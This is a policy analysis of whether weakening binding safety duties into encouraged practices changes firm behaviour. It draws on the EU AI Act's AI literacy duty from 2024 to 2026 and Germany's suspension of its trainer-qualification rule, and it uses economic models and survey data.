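# Does Turning Binding AI Safety Duties into Encouraged Practices Change What Firms Do?

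## Binding duties, encouraged practices and why a firm follows either

A government can make a safety measure a binding duty or an encouraged practice. A binding duty is a legal obligation on firms that an authority or a court can enforce. An encouraged practice is one that public bodies recommend or support but no law requires. A downgrade is a legal change that weakens an existing duty by suspending it, making it voluntary or requiring effort instead of a result. How firms respond to a downgrade became a pressing question for artificial intelligence in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed to remove firms' duty to train their staff in AI and have public bodies encourage the training instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the duty in a weaker form, on the grounds that a strict one did not suit every kind of firm and burdened small firms most.

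That duty falls on providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in its professional activity. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it is a deployer. Most firms that use AI are only deployers. The training is meant to give staff AI literacy, the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks.

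### From a guaranteed result to a recommendation

"Binding" and "voluntary" are the two ends of a scale, and most downgrades move a rule only part of the way along it.

The strictest duty is an obligation of result, which requires a stated outcome, as when a carrier promises to deliver a crate. An obligation of means is less strict and requires suitable steps whatever the outcome, as when a doctor agrees to treat a patient. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* traces the pair to the French scholar Demogue, who proposed it for contracts at the beginning of the twentieth century. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for commercial contracts reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, make the same distinction and measure best efforts by what "a reasonable person of the same kind" would do in the same circumstances.

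The difference matters most when someone tries to enforce the duty. If a firm must ensure that every operator of a machine can pass a test, an inspector needs only to find one who fails. If the firm must take suitable steps to train its operators, the inspector has to show that the steps fell short of what a reasonable firm would have taken, which is slower to prove and easier to dispute. A legislature can therefore lower a firm's risk of punishment considerably without repealing anything. The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff "to their best extent", which combined elements of both kinds of duty. The duty is now plainly an obligation of means, since firms must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

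Under a comply-or-explain rule, as in corporate governance codes for listed companies, a firm must either follow the recommended practice or publish its reasons for not doing so. A monitored voluntary code is less binding. Firms choose whether to sign, and an industry body or public agency then checks their performance and may publish the results, but a signatory that falls short usually faces nothing worse than embarrassment or expulsion. Plain encouragement, such as guidance, free courses, model policies or prizes, is the least binding.

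Encouraged practices can still bring material rewards. Innes and Sam (2008) describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency told companies that joining its 33/50 programme for reducing pollution would not affect how much enforcement attention they received. In its later Performance Track programme, the agency offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Both programmes were voluntary, but firms had more to gain from joining the second.

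Soft law consists of codes, guidelines, recommendations and common targets that are meant to guide conduct but have no binding legal force. The legal scholar Francis Snyder's definition, which Láncos (2019) calls the most widely accepted, adds that such rules may have indirect legal effects. For instance, a court deciding whether a firm was negligent may consider what official guidance recommended. Some soft law addresses governments and reaches firms only through them. Under the EU's open method of coordination, for example, governments set common objectives and review one another without sanctions. In *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth (2023) treat soft law as a continuum and list its attractions, which are that regulators can adopt it quickly and amend it as technology changes. They also report that its effect on behaviour has been rather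 limited in at least one field, gender equality.

### A firm's decision as a sum

Suppose that a firm judges a practice, such as a yearly training course, by what it costs and brings in per employee. It keeps the practice if

b + a + l + s ≥ c

where c is the cost. The firm's own benefit, b, is whatever the practice earns or saves directly, for example through fewer mistakes. The value of approval from customers, lenders, investors or staff is a. The liability avoided, l, is the damages and legal costs that the firm expects to escape because it can show that it took care. The expected sanction, s, is the chance that an authority catches a firm without the practice, multiplied by the penalty. With a chance of 2% and a penalty of 1,000 euros per employee, s is 20 euros.

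The idea behind s comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker treats law-breaking as an economic choice in which a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. He meant this to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences. Multiplying the chance by the penalty is a simplification, since it implies that halving the number of inspections has the same effect as halving the fine. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction has more effect than the severity of the punishment. If that is also true of firms, a government that keeps the fines but stops inspecting weakens the duty more than someone reading the statute would expect.

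The case for including a rests partly on *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), a study of 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that drew on about 70 interviews. It describes a company as operating under three licences: a legal one, an economic one from its markets and investors, and a social one from neighbours, campaigners and the wider public. The mills discharged on average 37% of the water pollutants that their permits allowed. Some of that gap was a safety margin against accidental violations, which belongs under s. But managers also said they most feared informal punishment by the public and the media. The researchers could not measure the strength of social pressure on each mill, so they relied on managers' accounts to judge its importance.

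Pulp mills are also large and smelly, and everyone nearby knows who runs them, which exposes them to more public pressure than most firms face. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that social pressure was generally weak and traditional regulation still essential. In *Motivating Management*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham interviewed managers in electroplating and chemicals. They found that sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than the fear of any particular penalty, and that small and medium-sized firms worried much more than large ones about every kind of deterrence. These studies suggest that a large, well-known company has more reason than a small one to keep a practice once it is no longer binding. If so, the small firms that lawmakers are usually most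 anxious to relieve of duties are also the most likely to drop the practice.

Downgrading a duty to a recommendation removes the sanction, s. It may also lower a, if customers no longer ask for proof of compliance, and l, if courts lose a statutory standard for judging whether the firm was careless. Let the net cost of the practice be its cost minus every benefit except avoiding the sanction, or c − b − a − l. Suppose, for illustration, that net costs are spread evenly across firms from −50 to +150 euros per employee. A firm complies if its net cost is no higher than s.

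| Situation | Net cost, before any change, of the firms that comply | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty, s = 20 | −50 to +20 | 70/200 = 35% |
| Sanction removed, s = 0 | −50 to 0 | 50/200 = 25% |
| Sanction removed and liability avoided falls by 10 | −50 to −10 | 40/200 = 20% |

Of every 35 firms that complied under the duty, 25 continue after the sanction is removed, because the practice pays for itself. Another five stop when they lose liability protection, an effect that may be unintended. If the expected sanction, s, was already close to zero because no authority inspected, removing it alone changes nothing.

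The size of the drop depends heavily on how firms' costs are spread. If costs were spread evenly from −5 to +15 euros, every firm would comply under a sanction of 20 euros, and 25% would comply without it. Removing the sanction would then lower compliance by 75 percentage points instead of 10, even though the final rate is the same in both cases. The effect of a downgrade depends on how many firms comply only because of the sanction, and a legislature seldom knows that number in advance.

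### What the sum leaves out

The model treats a legal duty as a price, which leaves out the law's influence on social norms. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, explores how law can make statements as well as control behaviour directly, and how lawmakers might design such statements to change norms. People may follow a rule because they take its existence as a sign of what decent people do. In the model's terms, the law would then raise a, or give managers their own reason to act, which belongs in b, and repeal would lower both.

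Voting offers a clean test, because some places have made it compulsory with almost no penalty. Five of the 26 Swiss cantons once had a legal duty to vote, in most cases with a fine of no more than about a dollar, and four of them dropped it at different times. Funk (2007), in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, compared turnout across cantons and years and found that abolition significantly reduced it, though the size of the fall varied widely between cantons. The bare model predicts no change, because s was near zero. The Indian state of Karnataka made the opposite change in 2015, when it adopted compulsory voting without penalties. The University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout* reports that turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points as a result.

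A duty without a penalty does not always change behavior. In the 1920s the canton of Vaud fined non-voters two francs, more than an hour's average pay in the metal industry, while Ticino introduced a duty with no punishment, and turnout responded only in Vaud. Firms also differ from voters, because a company with a legal department will notice that the penalty has gone, and a small workshop may never have heard of the duty. The voting studies make it plausible that repealing a rule can do damage even where nobody enforced it, but they are a poor guide to how much damage to expect among firms.

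A firm may also act voluntarily because it expects a binding rule if voluntary action fails. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models this threat of legislation with one regulator and one polluter. In the model, a voluntary agreement that benefits both always exists, and the amount of pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely the law is. For example, a firm that sees a 50% chance of a law costing it 100 euros per employee should be willing to spend up to 50 euros per employee to prevent it, but no more than 10 euros if the chance is 10%.

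When many firms are involved, each can hope that the others will do enough to avert legislation. Segerson and Miceli find that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a joint target, and find that a subgroup of firms still has an incentive to take part while the rest free-ride. Both results come from models, but Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Lawmakers who have just relaxed a binding duty will have trouble convincing firms of such a threat, unless the new law sets a date for review.

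Habit and sunk cost, however, encourage firms to keep a practice after it stops being binding. Much of the cost comes at the start, when the firm writes the course, buys the equipment and appoints someone to run it. Suppose a training scheme costs 60 euros per employee to set up and 20 a year to run. A firm without the scheme has to weigh both figures, while a firm that already has it weighs only the 20. If a duty lasts long enough for firms to set up a practice, they may therefore keep it even though they would never have started it voluntarily. Routine also helps, because someone has to propose stopping and the firm has to agree. Both effects fade as trainers retire and course material goes out of date, and firms founded after the downgrade never paid the start-up cost. A survey one year after a downgrade may therefore find very little change even if a survey after six years would find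 a lot.

The model also assumes that a firm either has a practice or does not, which leaves out symbolic compliance, where a firm adopts the visible form of a practice, such as a policy or a course, without the conduct it is meant to produce. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea from American employment law. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced personnel practices in 52 organisations over time and concluded that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate, which encouraged due process at work well beyond any particular legal command. This is a favourable example of the signalling effect. Edelman's 1992 article, which the podcast Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises, is more troubling. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so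 employers had to decide for themselves what it meant and how to measure their compliance. An employer can then write a policy and open an equal-opportunity office, and both will look like compliance whatever happens to hiring. *Working Law*, by Edelman (2016), examines this process in the courts and includes a chapter on their deference to symbolic compliance. Where judges accept the policy as proof of good faith, the firm receives l just for having the policy.

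An obligation of means is especially open to this, because a firm can present almost any measure as a suitable step.

### Paper, conduct and result

Because compliance can be symbolic, reading any study of what firms do requires separating three outcomes. A firm can adopt a practice on paper, by writing the policy or buying the training course. It can carry the practice out, so that staff attend, learn something and work differently. And the practice can achieve its intended result, such as fewer injuries or fewer wrongly rejected applicants. Each can happen without the next. Turnout in the Swiss cantons, for example, measures the second outcome, whether people voted, but not whether the extra voters made elections better.

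Downgrading a duty to an encouraged practice can end the practice while leaving the policy on paper. Suppose that, per employee, a paper training policy costs a firm 10 euros and real training costs 50. Either one brings 20 euros in approval and avoided liability, because outsiders see only the policy. Real training also brings the firm 30 euros in benefits of its own. Under the duty, inspectors test the staff rather than the files, so only real training avoids a sanction of 20 euros. Counting the avoided sanction as a gain, real training leaves the firm 20 euros better off (30 + 20 + 20 − 50) and the paper policy 10 (20 − 10), so the firm trains its staff. Without the sanction, the gain from real training falls to zero while the paper policy still yields 10, so the firm keeps the policy but stops the training. A researcher who counted only policies would find that the downgrade had no effect.

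If the inspectors had looked only at files, the firm would have had the policy only on paper from the start, and the downgrade would have changed nothing that mattered. The number of policies is the same whether or not inspectors look beyond the files.

### Why a real downgrade is better evidence than a comparison of volunteers

Comparing firms that volunteer for a practice with firms that do not can mislead researchers about whether encouragement works, because of self-selection. Volunteers differ from other firms before they start. In the worked example, the firms that comply without a sanction are those whose net cost is zero or less, and they may well be better managed in other ways. Suppose that careful firms have two accidents a year per thousand workers and careless firms have five, and that a safety course has no effect on either. If only careful firms take the course, their accident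 rate will still be 60% lower than that of the other firms. Statistical adjustment for size or industry helps only as far as the researcher can measure what makes a firm careful.

A real downgrade avoids much of this problem because it changes the rule for willing and unwilling firms alike. Researchers can follow the same firms before and after, and if another region or class of firm keeps the duty, they can subtract the change that would have happened anyway. Funk could do this with the Swiss cantons because some had dropped the voting duty, one kept it, and most had none in the years studied.

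Downgrades have their own weaknesses as evidence. Governments tend to relax a duty when firms are complaining about it, compliance is already poor or the economy is in trouble, and any of these can change behaviour by itself. Firms that expect the change may stop complying early, so a before-and-after comparison can understate its effect. Others may continue because they have already paid the costs of complying, so the first years after a repeal are weak evidence of what firms would have done had the duty never existed. If the duty was to report, lifting it can also remove the figures a researcher would need.

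## The European Union's AI literacy duty, 2024 to 2026

Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out firms' duty to make their staff competent in AI. The article has applied since 2 February 2025, and its present wording dates from 27 July 2026. Between those dates, the European Parliament rejected the Commission's plan to rely on encouragement. The duty is still binding, but firms must now take measures to support AI literacy rather than ensure that staff reach a certain level of it.

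The EU's AI literacy duty is poor evidence of whether weakening a duty changes what firms do, because no authority had the power to supervise the stronger wording before the weaker wording replaced it. Otherwise the change ought to have been good evidence, since legislators weakened the duty for every firm on a known day.

### Article 4, clause by clause

Under the 2024 version of the *EU AI Act*, every provider and deployer had to act to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, though only "to their best extent". The duty covered a firm's staff and anyone else who operated AI on its behalf, such as a contractor. In choosing its measures, the firm had to consider how much these people already knew, the setting in which they would use the system, and the people it would be used on. A bank whose loan officers relied on a credit-scoring tool therefore had to do more than a florist whose assistant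 drafted advertisements with a chatbot.

Those considerations are still in the law almost word for word. The versions differ in who had to act, and to what end.

| Version | Who had to act | What they had to do | Level of literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure literacy, to their best extent | "Sufficient" |
| Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage firms to ensure literacy | "Sufficient", as an aim only |
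| Draft Council position, February 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage firms, with common objectives from the AI Board | "Sufficient", as an aim only |
| Parliament's position, 26 March 2026 | Providers and deployers, with guidance from the Commission | Take measures to support literacy | Improvement, with no set level |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states | Take measures to support the development of literacy | No specific level for any individual |

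The Commission's proposal was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, it would have replaced firms' obligation with a requirement for the Commission and member states to promote AI literacy. The text would still have mentioned a sufficient level of literacy, but as something firms were encouraged to reach. A firm that ignored the encouragement would not have breached Article 4.

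National governments, which negotiate in the Council, at first worked from the same idea. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains a February draft that kept the encouragement and gave the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, the new task of recommending common objectives. Estonia objected that every job now needs digital skills, and that public bodies should support firms, especially small ones, instead of taking over their obligation. It argued that this support could differ from firm to firm, so no single solution was needed.

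The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its position on 26 March. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, for amendments that included a duty to help improve staff's AI literacy. The vote covered the whole package, so the margin does not measure support for this clause. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) summarises the amendment as placing an explicit obligation on both providers and deployers and requiring the Commission to issue guidance. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces each provision to its origin and finds that the final Article 4 follows Parliament's text almost word for word.

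The final text replaces "ensure" with "support the development of" and drops "sufficient level" and "to their best extent". A firm that does nothing still breaks the law. A bank that sends its loan officers on a course about writing advertisements probably does too, because its measures must still take account of the staff and the system.

How much weaker the new wording is in practice is open to dispute. Even under the 2024 wording, a firm that had tried hard and failed could have pointed to the words "to their best extent". The main change is that inspectors now have to start with what the firm did, which it can show from its files, rather than with what its staff know.

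Article 4 also has two new paragraphs that bind public bodies. The Commission and member states must support firms' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance. The AI Board must recommend common objectives, much as governments do when they coordinate at European level without sanctions. The Commission had proposed replacing firms' duty with public support, but Article 4 now requires both.

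### The argument over who should carry the duty

Parliament and the member states added the duty while negotiating the AI Act, so the impact assessment for the Commission's original bill did not cover it. In 2025 the Commission argued that a single duty for every firm, whatever the risk of its systems, could not suit them all, did not achieve its purpose, and created extra work, particularly for smaller firms. Businesses had complained that nobody knew what "sufficient" AI literacy meant, which left authorities wide discretion to decide.

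There was little evidence for the claim that the duty was ineffective. The duty was nine months old, no authority supervised it, and the Commission relied on accounts from firms and other stakeholders rather than any measurement of what staff knew. In the final regulation, EU legislators repeated the points about unsuitability and burden but left out the claim that the duty was ineffective. They used much the same reasons to justify giving firms a lighter duty rather than none.

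Money was the Commission's more concrete argument. Niestadt reports an estimated saving of 222.75 million euros a year from the change to Article 4. That is more than half of the 429.5 million that the Commission expected, at most, from all its amendments to the AI Act. The calculation is short:

1.65 million enterprises × 13.5% that use AI × 1,000 euros = 222.75 million euros

The count covers enterprises with ten or more employees, and the 13.5% is the 2024 figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. By 2025 the share had risen to 20%, which would raise the result to 330 million euros. The 1,000 euros is an assumption that draws on a Commission survey of organisations that had pledged to prepare early for the AI Act, to which 44 replied. About 36% of those who answered the question put their extra yearly cost at up to 10,000 euros, and about 17% at between 10,000 and 50,000. Large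 firms were over-represented, so the Commission reduced the figure to what it thought an average firm would spend beyond the training it would do anyway.

That last condition makes the savings estimate a forecast of firms' behaviour. If the 1,000 euros pay for training that a firm would otherwise skip, the firm saves the money only by cutting the training. If they pay for lawyers and paperwork, dropping the duty saves money and harms nobody. The survey gives some support to the second possibility. Just over half of those who answered said that uncertainty about the requirements had caused them extra costs, even though they had been promoting AI literacy before the law required it. But clearer guidance could also have removed those costs. Niestadt notes that small and medium-sized firms in the Commission's consultation asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal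 changes.

The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* disputes that description of the wider package and calls the calculation of projected savings overly simplistic and one-sided. That criticism applies well to Article 4, because the estimate leaves out the value of what staff learn.

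The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA welcomed the proposal on literacy. The European consumer organisation BEUC opposed it, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the original duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The most prominent objection came in a January 2026 joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the application of EU privacy law. They argued that public support should complement the firms' duty, not replace it.

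The two sides disagreed, in effect, about why firms fail to train their staff. If firms lack money or do not know where to start, free courses and good examples may be enough. If managers see no reason to release staff for an afternoon, free courses will go unused until something else gives managers a reason. The Commission maintained that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not firms face sanctions, and for many firms it may be. Those firms would have trained their staff under any of the wordings, so the dispute matters only for the others.

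### Supervision began a week too late

The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* states that national market surveillance authorities, which member states choose, supervise and enforce Article 4. Their powers started long after the duty did. According to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*, the Commission confirmed in May 2025 that regulators would not enforce the duty until 3 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) gives the date as 2 August, when the provisions on enforcement powers took effect.

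The new wording entered into force on 27 July 2026, six or seven days before supervision could begin. The earlier, stronger wording therefore applied for almost 18 months without supervision by any market surveillance authority.

Fines for breaching Article 4 are also uncertain. The AI Act sets maximum fines at EU level for a list of breaches, but MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026) notes that Article 4 is not on the list. According to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), Article 99(1) leaves the penalties to national law. Both sources are company web pages, but National Law Review gives the same account of the Commission's position. A firm's exposure thus depends on which country it is in and whether that country has an authority ready to act. Niestadt reports delays in naming these authorities. MuchSkills adds that a documented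 gap in training could count against a firm when a regulator investigates it for another breach.

No authority could impose the sanction in the decision model until August 2026. Firms could still take it into account, because they knew that supervision was coming. The Commission's guidance addressed whether authorities could later penalise breaches dating back to February 2025. Private enforcement was possible from the start, according to Ropes & Gray, so the model's other legal benefit, avoided liability, did not depend on the authorities.

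The incentive to prepare was probably strongest in the first nine months and weaker after 19 November 2025, when firms learned that the duty might disappear. In the earlier illustration with evenly spread costs, an expected sanction of 20 euros per employee led 35% of firms to comply. If firms then gave the duty a 50% chance of surviving, the expected sanction would fall to 10 euros, and only 30% would have reason to prepare. The proposal alone could therefore have reduced compliance, even though it never became law in that form.

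The summer of 2026 then brought two opposite changes in quick succession. The law began to require less, while sanctions, previously a distant prospect, became a real though small one. Even if surveys in 2027 find more training than in 2025, the weaker wording may have reduced training, since the start of supervision could have outweighed its effect. The case also cannot show what firms do when enforcement stops, because enforcement had never started. The first 18 months could in principle show whether an unsupervised duty changes conduct anyway, as penalty-free voting duties sometimes have.

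The model also suggests that the present duty can move firms from doing nothing to doing something, but has much less effect on firms that already do a little. Suppose that a free online course costs a firm 10 euros per employee in working time and attendance records, while thorough training costs 50. If the firm sees no other benefit in either, an expected sanction of 20 euros per employee is reason enough to run the course. It is no reason to do more, provided that the authority accepts the course as a suitable measure.

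### What firms have to do to comply

The minimum that firms must do depends largely on official guidance. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator that mainly oversees energy and telecommunications networks, explains the duty under its new wording in *AI literacy*. Firms should give staff a general understanding of AI, work out whether they are a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of the particular system and keep up with developments. They do not have to hold standardised courses, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer.

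The agency suggests that a firm first establish who works with which AI system, for what purpose and at what risk. The firm would then design measures that suit those people, from self-study to multi-stage courses, and set goals and responsibilities. Afterwards it would record what it did, what the measures covered, how long they lasted and who took part, and check from time to time whether they worked. The proposed training content, which is not binding, starts with the basics of data and AI, moves on to the firm's own systems and their legal classification, and finishes with training for particular roles.

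Keeping records is also a recommendation, but the agency supports it with a warning that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a firm's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. That risk of liability may matter more to many firms than a fine that their country may not have set.

The page also keeps an older passage about measures "for ensuring AI literacy", with nearly the same recommendations. The clearest difference is that, under the newer guidance, firms need not guarantee specific levels of literacy. If the agency inspects firms according to its advice, a German firm that followed the earlier guidance has little to change.

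The European Commission published its *AI Literacy* questions and answers in May 2025, while the duty still had its original wording. The Commission already asked firms to keep internal records, but not to get an external certificate. Under the answers, as Data Protection Report describes them, staff with deep technical knowledge may still need training because they may not know the legal and ethical side, and having a person check the system's output does not exempt a firm from training, since that person needs to understand the system more than anyone. If contractors' staff work with the AI, the firm can train them itself or require the training by contract, according to the National Law Review.

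*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, sets out a more detailed scheme. It groups people by how they deal with AI, not by seniority. Everyone gets general awareness training, including on the fact that AI systems make things up, and the firm keeps a record of it. People who need a particular system for their job learn how it fails and how to check its output, and the firm documents why the training suits the role. The firm also assesses the competence of people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, documents the assessment and reviews it at least once a year. The scheme is voluntary and goes far beyond what the Bundesnetzagentur asks for.

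Interface advises against certificates for now. It argues that nobody yet has a good way to measure AI literacy at work, so certificates could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. It cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests had been built for students and the general public, and that researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity. In the dispute over the 2024 wording, this lack of a good measure supports firms' complaint that they could not tell what level of literacy was sufficient. It also means the Commission had no instrument for finding out whether the duty had failed to produce that level.

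Interface also observes that company training often focuses on productivity and using tools. A firm can therefore report that it trains its staff in AI when it has only taught them to write better prompts. Article 4 covers more, since AI literacy includes awareness of risks and possible harm.

### What German firms did in 2025

The best figures on training under the original duty come from Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, surveyed 604 firms with at least 20 employees by telephone in July and August 2025, about half a year after the duty began. It asked whether they trained their staff in using AI.

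| Training in the use of AI | Share of all firms |
|---|---|
| Offered to all staff | 8% |
| Offered to most staff | 21% |
| Offered to selected staff | 25% |
| None | 43% |
| No answer or don't know | 4% |

The percentages refer to all firms, and only 36% used AI, so the 43% without training cannot be read as the share that broke the law. Article 4 does not apply to a firm that neither develops nor uses AI. The firms without training could all have been among the 64% that did not use AI, or they could have included every firm that did. The published totals are therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 100% of AI-using firms lacking training. Even an AI-using firm without courses may have complied in another way, for example with written guidance.

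A substantial part of AI training in Germany did not depend on a legal duty that already applied. Altogether, 54% of firms offered training to at least some staff, 18 percentage points more than the share that used AI. So at least a third of the firms that offered training said they did not use AI. The law did not require these firms to train staff unless they were developing AI. Some may have been preparing to use AI and to comply once they did. Others may have worried about what their employees were already doing, since 42% of firms knew or assumed that staff used generative AI the firm had not provided.

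Many firms also did not realize that the law applied to them. Only 23% thought that the AI Act affected them as users of AI and 1% as providers, while 30% were still checking and 11% had not looked into the Act. Since 36% used AI, at least a third of the AI-using firms did not count themselves as affected. Some respondents may have been thinking of the stricter rules for high-risk systems. But a firm that does not know about a duty expects no penalty for ignoring it, whether or not the law provides for one. A letter from a trade association might influence such firms more than a change in the duty's wording would.

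Bitkom's survey leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees. The Commission worried most about the burden on these firms, but the survey doesn't show whether they trained anyone.

In March and April 2025, Bitkom asked 513 employed people whether their employer offered further training in AI. Twenty per cent had taken such training, 6% had an offer they had not used, and 70% had no offer. The 26% of workers with an offer is well below the 54% of firms offering training, but differences in what the figures measure explain part of the gap. A firm with 500 employees counts as offering training even if it trains only five of them. The workers also included people in very small firms and were interviewed a few months earlier.

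Roughly three in four workers who were offered training had taken it. Some were probably required to, and employers may have offered it to those most likely to accept. Still, the figures suggest that the main obstacle was employers not offering training, rather than workers being reluctant to take it. This supports those who wanted to keep a duty on employers, though it does not show that the duty led any employer to offer training it would not otherwise have offered.

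Bitkom also reports that 45% of employees use AI at work with their employer's knowledge. If that figure and the 20% with training are shares of the same group of workers, more than half of those who openly use AI had received no training from their employer. This is a closer measure of the gap that Article 4 is meant to close than the 43% of firms. It still does not show how often employers breach the duty, because guidance and on-the-job instruction also count as measures under Article 4.

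### Why the duty's own effect is hard to isolate

Neither survey can show what the duty achieved, because each describes one moment and neither compares firms under the duty with similar firms outside it. Repeated surveys would not isolate the duty's effect by themselves, because AI use spread quickly in the same period. Bitkom found that the share of German firms using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. A firm that buys an AI system has its own reason to teach people to use it, so training would probably have increased without any law.

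The figures for the whole EU raise the same difficulty, because they indicate how many firms the duty covers, not how many train their staff. Interface cites Eurostat's finding that 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large enterprises, the share was 55%. National shares ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, so a simple comparison of training between countries would mislead. Danish firms would probably train more people than Romanian ones whatever the law required.

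Countries without the duty would make a more natural comparison. According to Interface, the EU is the only region that legally requires organisations across the economy to address AI literacy. In the United States, an executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but does not require employers to take part. A voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks recommends that organisations give staff risk training relevant to their duties, but never uses the term AI literacy. China has concentrated on schools, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils in compulsory AI courses.

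Britain comes closest to what the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its government works with companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030, a target it raised in January 2026 from 7.5 million. A public website offers free short courses, and those who complete them earn a government-backed digital badge. If British firms trained as many people as similar German firms, the duty might add nothing to encouragement, or Britain might have put more effort into encouraging training. A fair test would have to account for the size of the public programmes and the use of AI.

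Firms plan to train staff even where no law requires it. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of employers worldwide, cited by Interface, 77% intended to retrain or further train staff to work alongside AI. But employers may not act on that intention, and the figure covers training for productivity as well as for safety. Bitkom found that 54% of German firms offered any training, and the gap between the two figures may reflect the difference between planning training and providing it more than differences between countries.

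Both Bitkom surveys predate the new wording, so they can serve as a baseline for studying its effects. The wording changed for every firm in the EU on the same day, so no member state kept the old version for comparison. The effect of supervision is easier to study because some member states were late in naming their authorities. Researchers could compare AI-using firms in countries that had an authority ready in August 2026 with AI-using firms of the same size and industry in countries that did not. If training then grew faster in the first group, supervision would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to survey workers as well as managers and test what people had learned, because a firm that expects an inspection of its files has a strong reason to document training.

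## Germany's suspension of the trainer qualification rule, 2003 to 2009

From August 2003 to July 2009, German firms could train apprentices without proving that their trainers knew how to teach. The federal government suspended the requirement because young people could not find enough training places. This is the closest precedent for relaxing a duty on firms to make their staff competent in AI, because it also concerned what a firm's own employees must know, and a public institute surveyed firms while the suspension was in force. Far fewer firms used the exemption than the government had hoped. Most established training firms still had qualified trainers. New firms that relied on the exemption lost more of their apprentices, though the missing qualification may explain only part of that.

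### A certificate for the person in charge

German apprentices learn an occupation partly in a firm and partly at a vocational school. A firm may train them only if its premises and the trainer it names as responsible are both suitable. The trainer needs both the skills of the occupation and the ability to teach them (Ulmer and Gutschow 2009, *Die Ausbilder-Eignungsverordnung 2009*). The Ausbilder-Eignungsverordnung (AEVO), a regulation from 1972, sets out how to prove the ability to teach, usually by passing an exam. The preparatory course took several weeks and cost more than 500 euros (Hartung, *Die Aussetzung der Ausbilder-Eignungs-Verordnung (AEVO)*), and a small firm had to do without the trainer in the meantime.

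Only the named trainer needs the certificate, not the skilled workers who teach apprentices alongside their ordinary jobs. Master craftsmen prove their teaching ability as part of the master's exam. The rule does not apply to the free professions, such as doctors and lawyers.

The chambers, regional bodies for the crafts and for industry and commerce, usually enforce the rule. They decide whether a firm may train apprentices, must act if they find shortcomings, and can forbid a firm to take on apprentices. A firm without a certified trainer therefore risked being refused before training began, unless the chamber granted one of the exemptions the AEVO had always allowed.

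### What the government suspended and what it kept

The suspension was part of a campaign that the government launched with business associations and trade unions in April 2003. Some businesses had called the trainer qualification rule (AEVO) a bureaucratic hurdle. The education minister, Edelgard Bulmahn, expected up to 20,000 additional firms a year to use the change to offer more places, according to Ulmer and Jablonka (2008) in *Die Aussetzung der Ausbilder-Eignungsverordnung (AEVO) und ihre Auswirkungen*, the full evaluation that the ministry commissioned from the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB). The suspension was due to end in July 2008. The government then extended it to apprenticeships that began before 1 August 2009, according to Ulmer, Bott and colleagues (2008) in *Wirkungsanalyse der Aussetzung der Ausbilder-Eignungsverordnung (AEVO)*.

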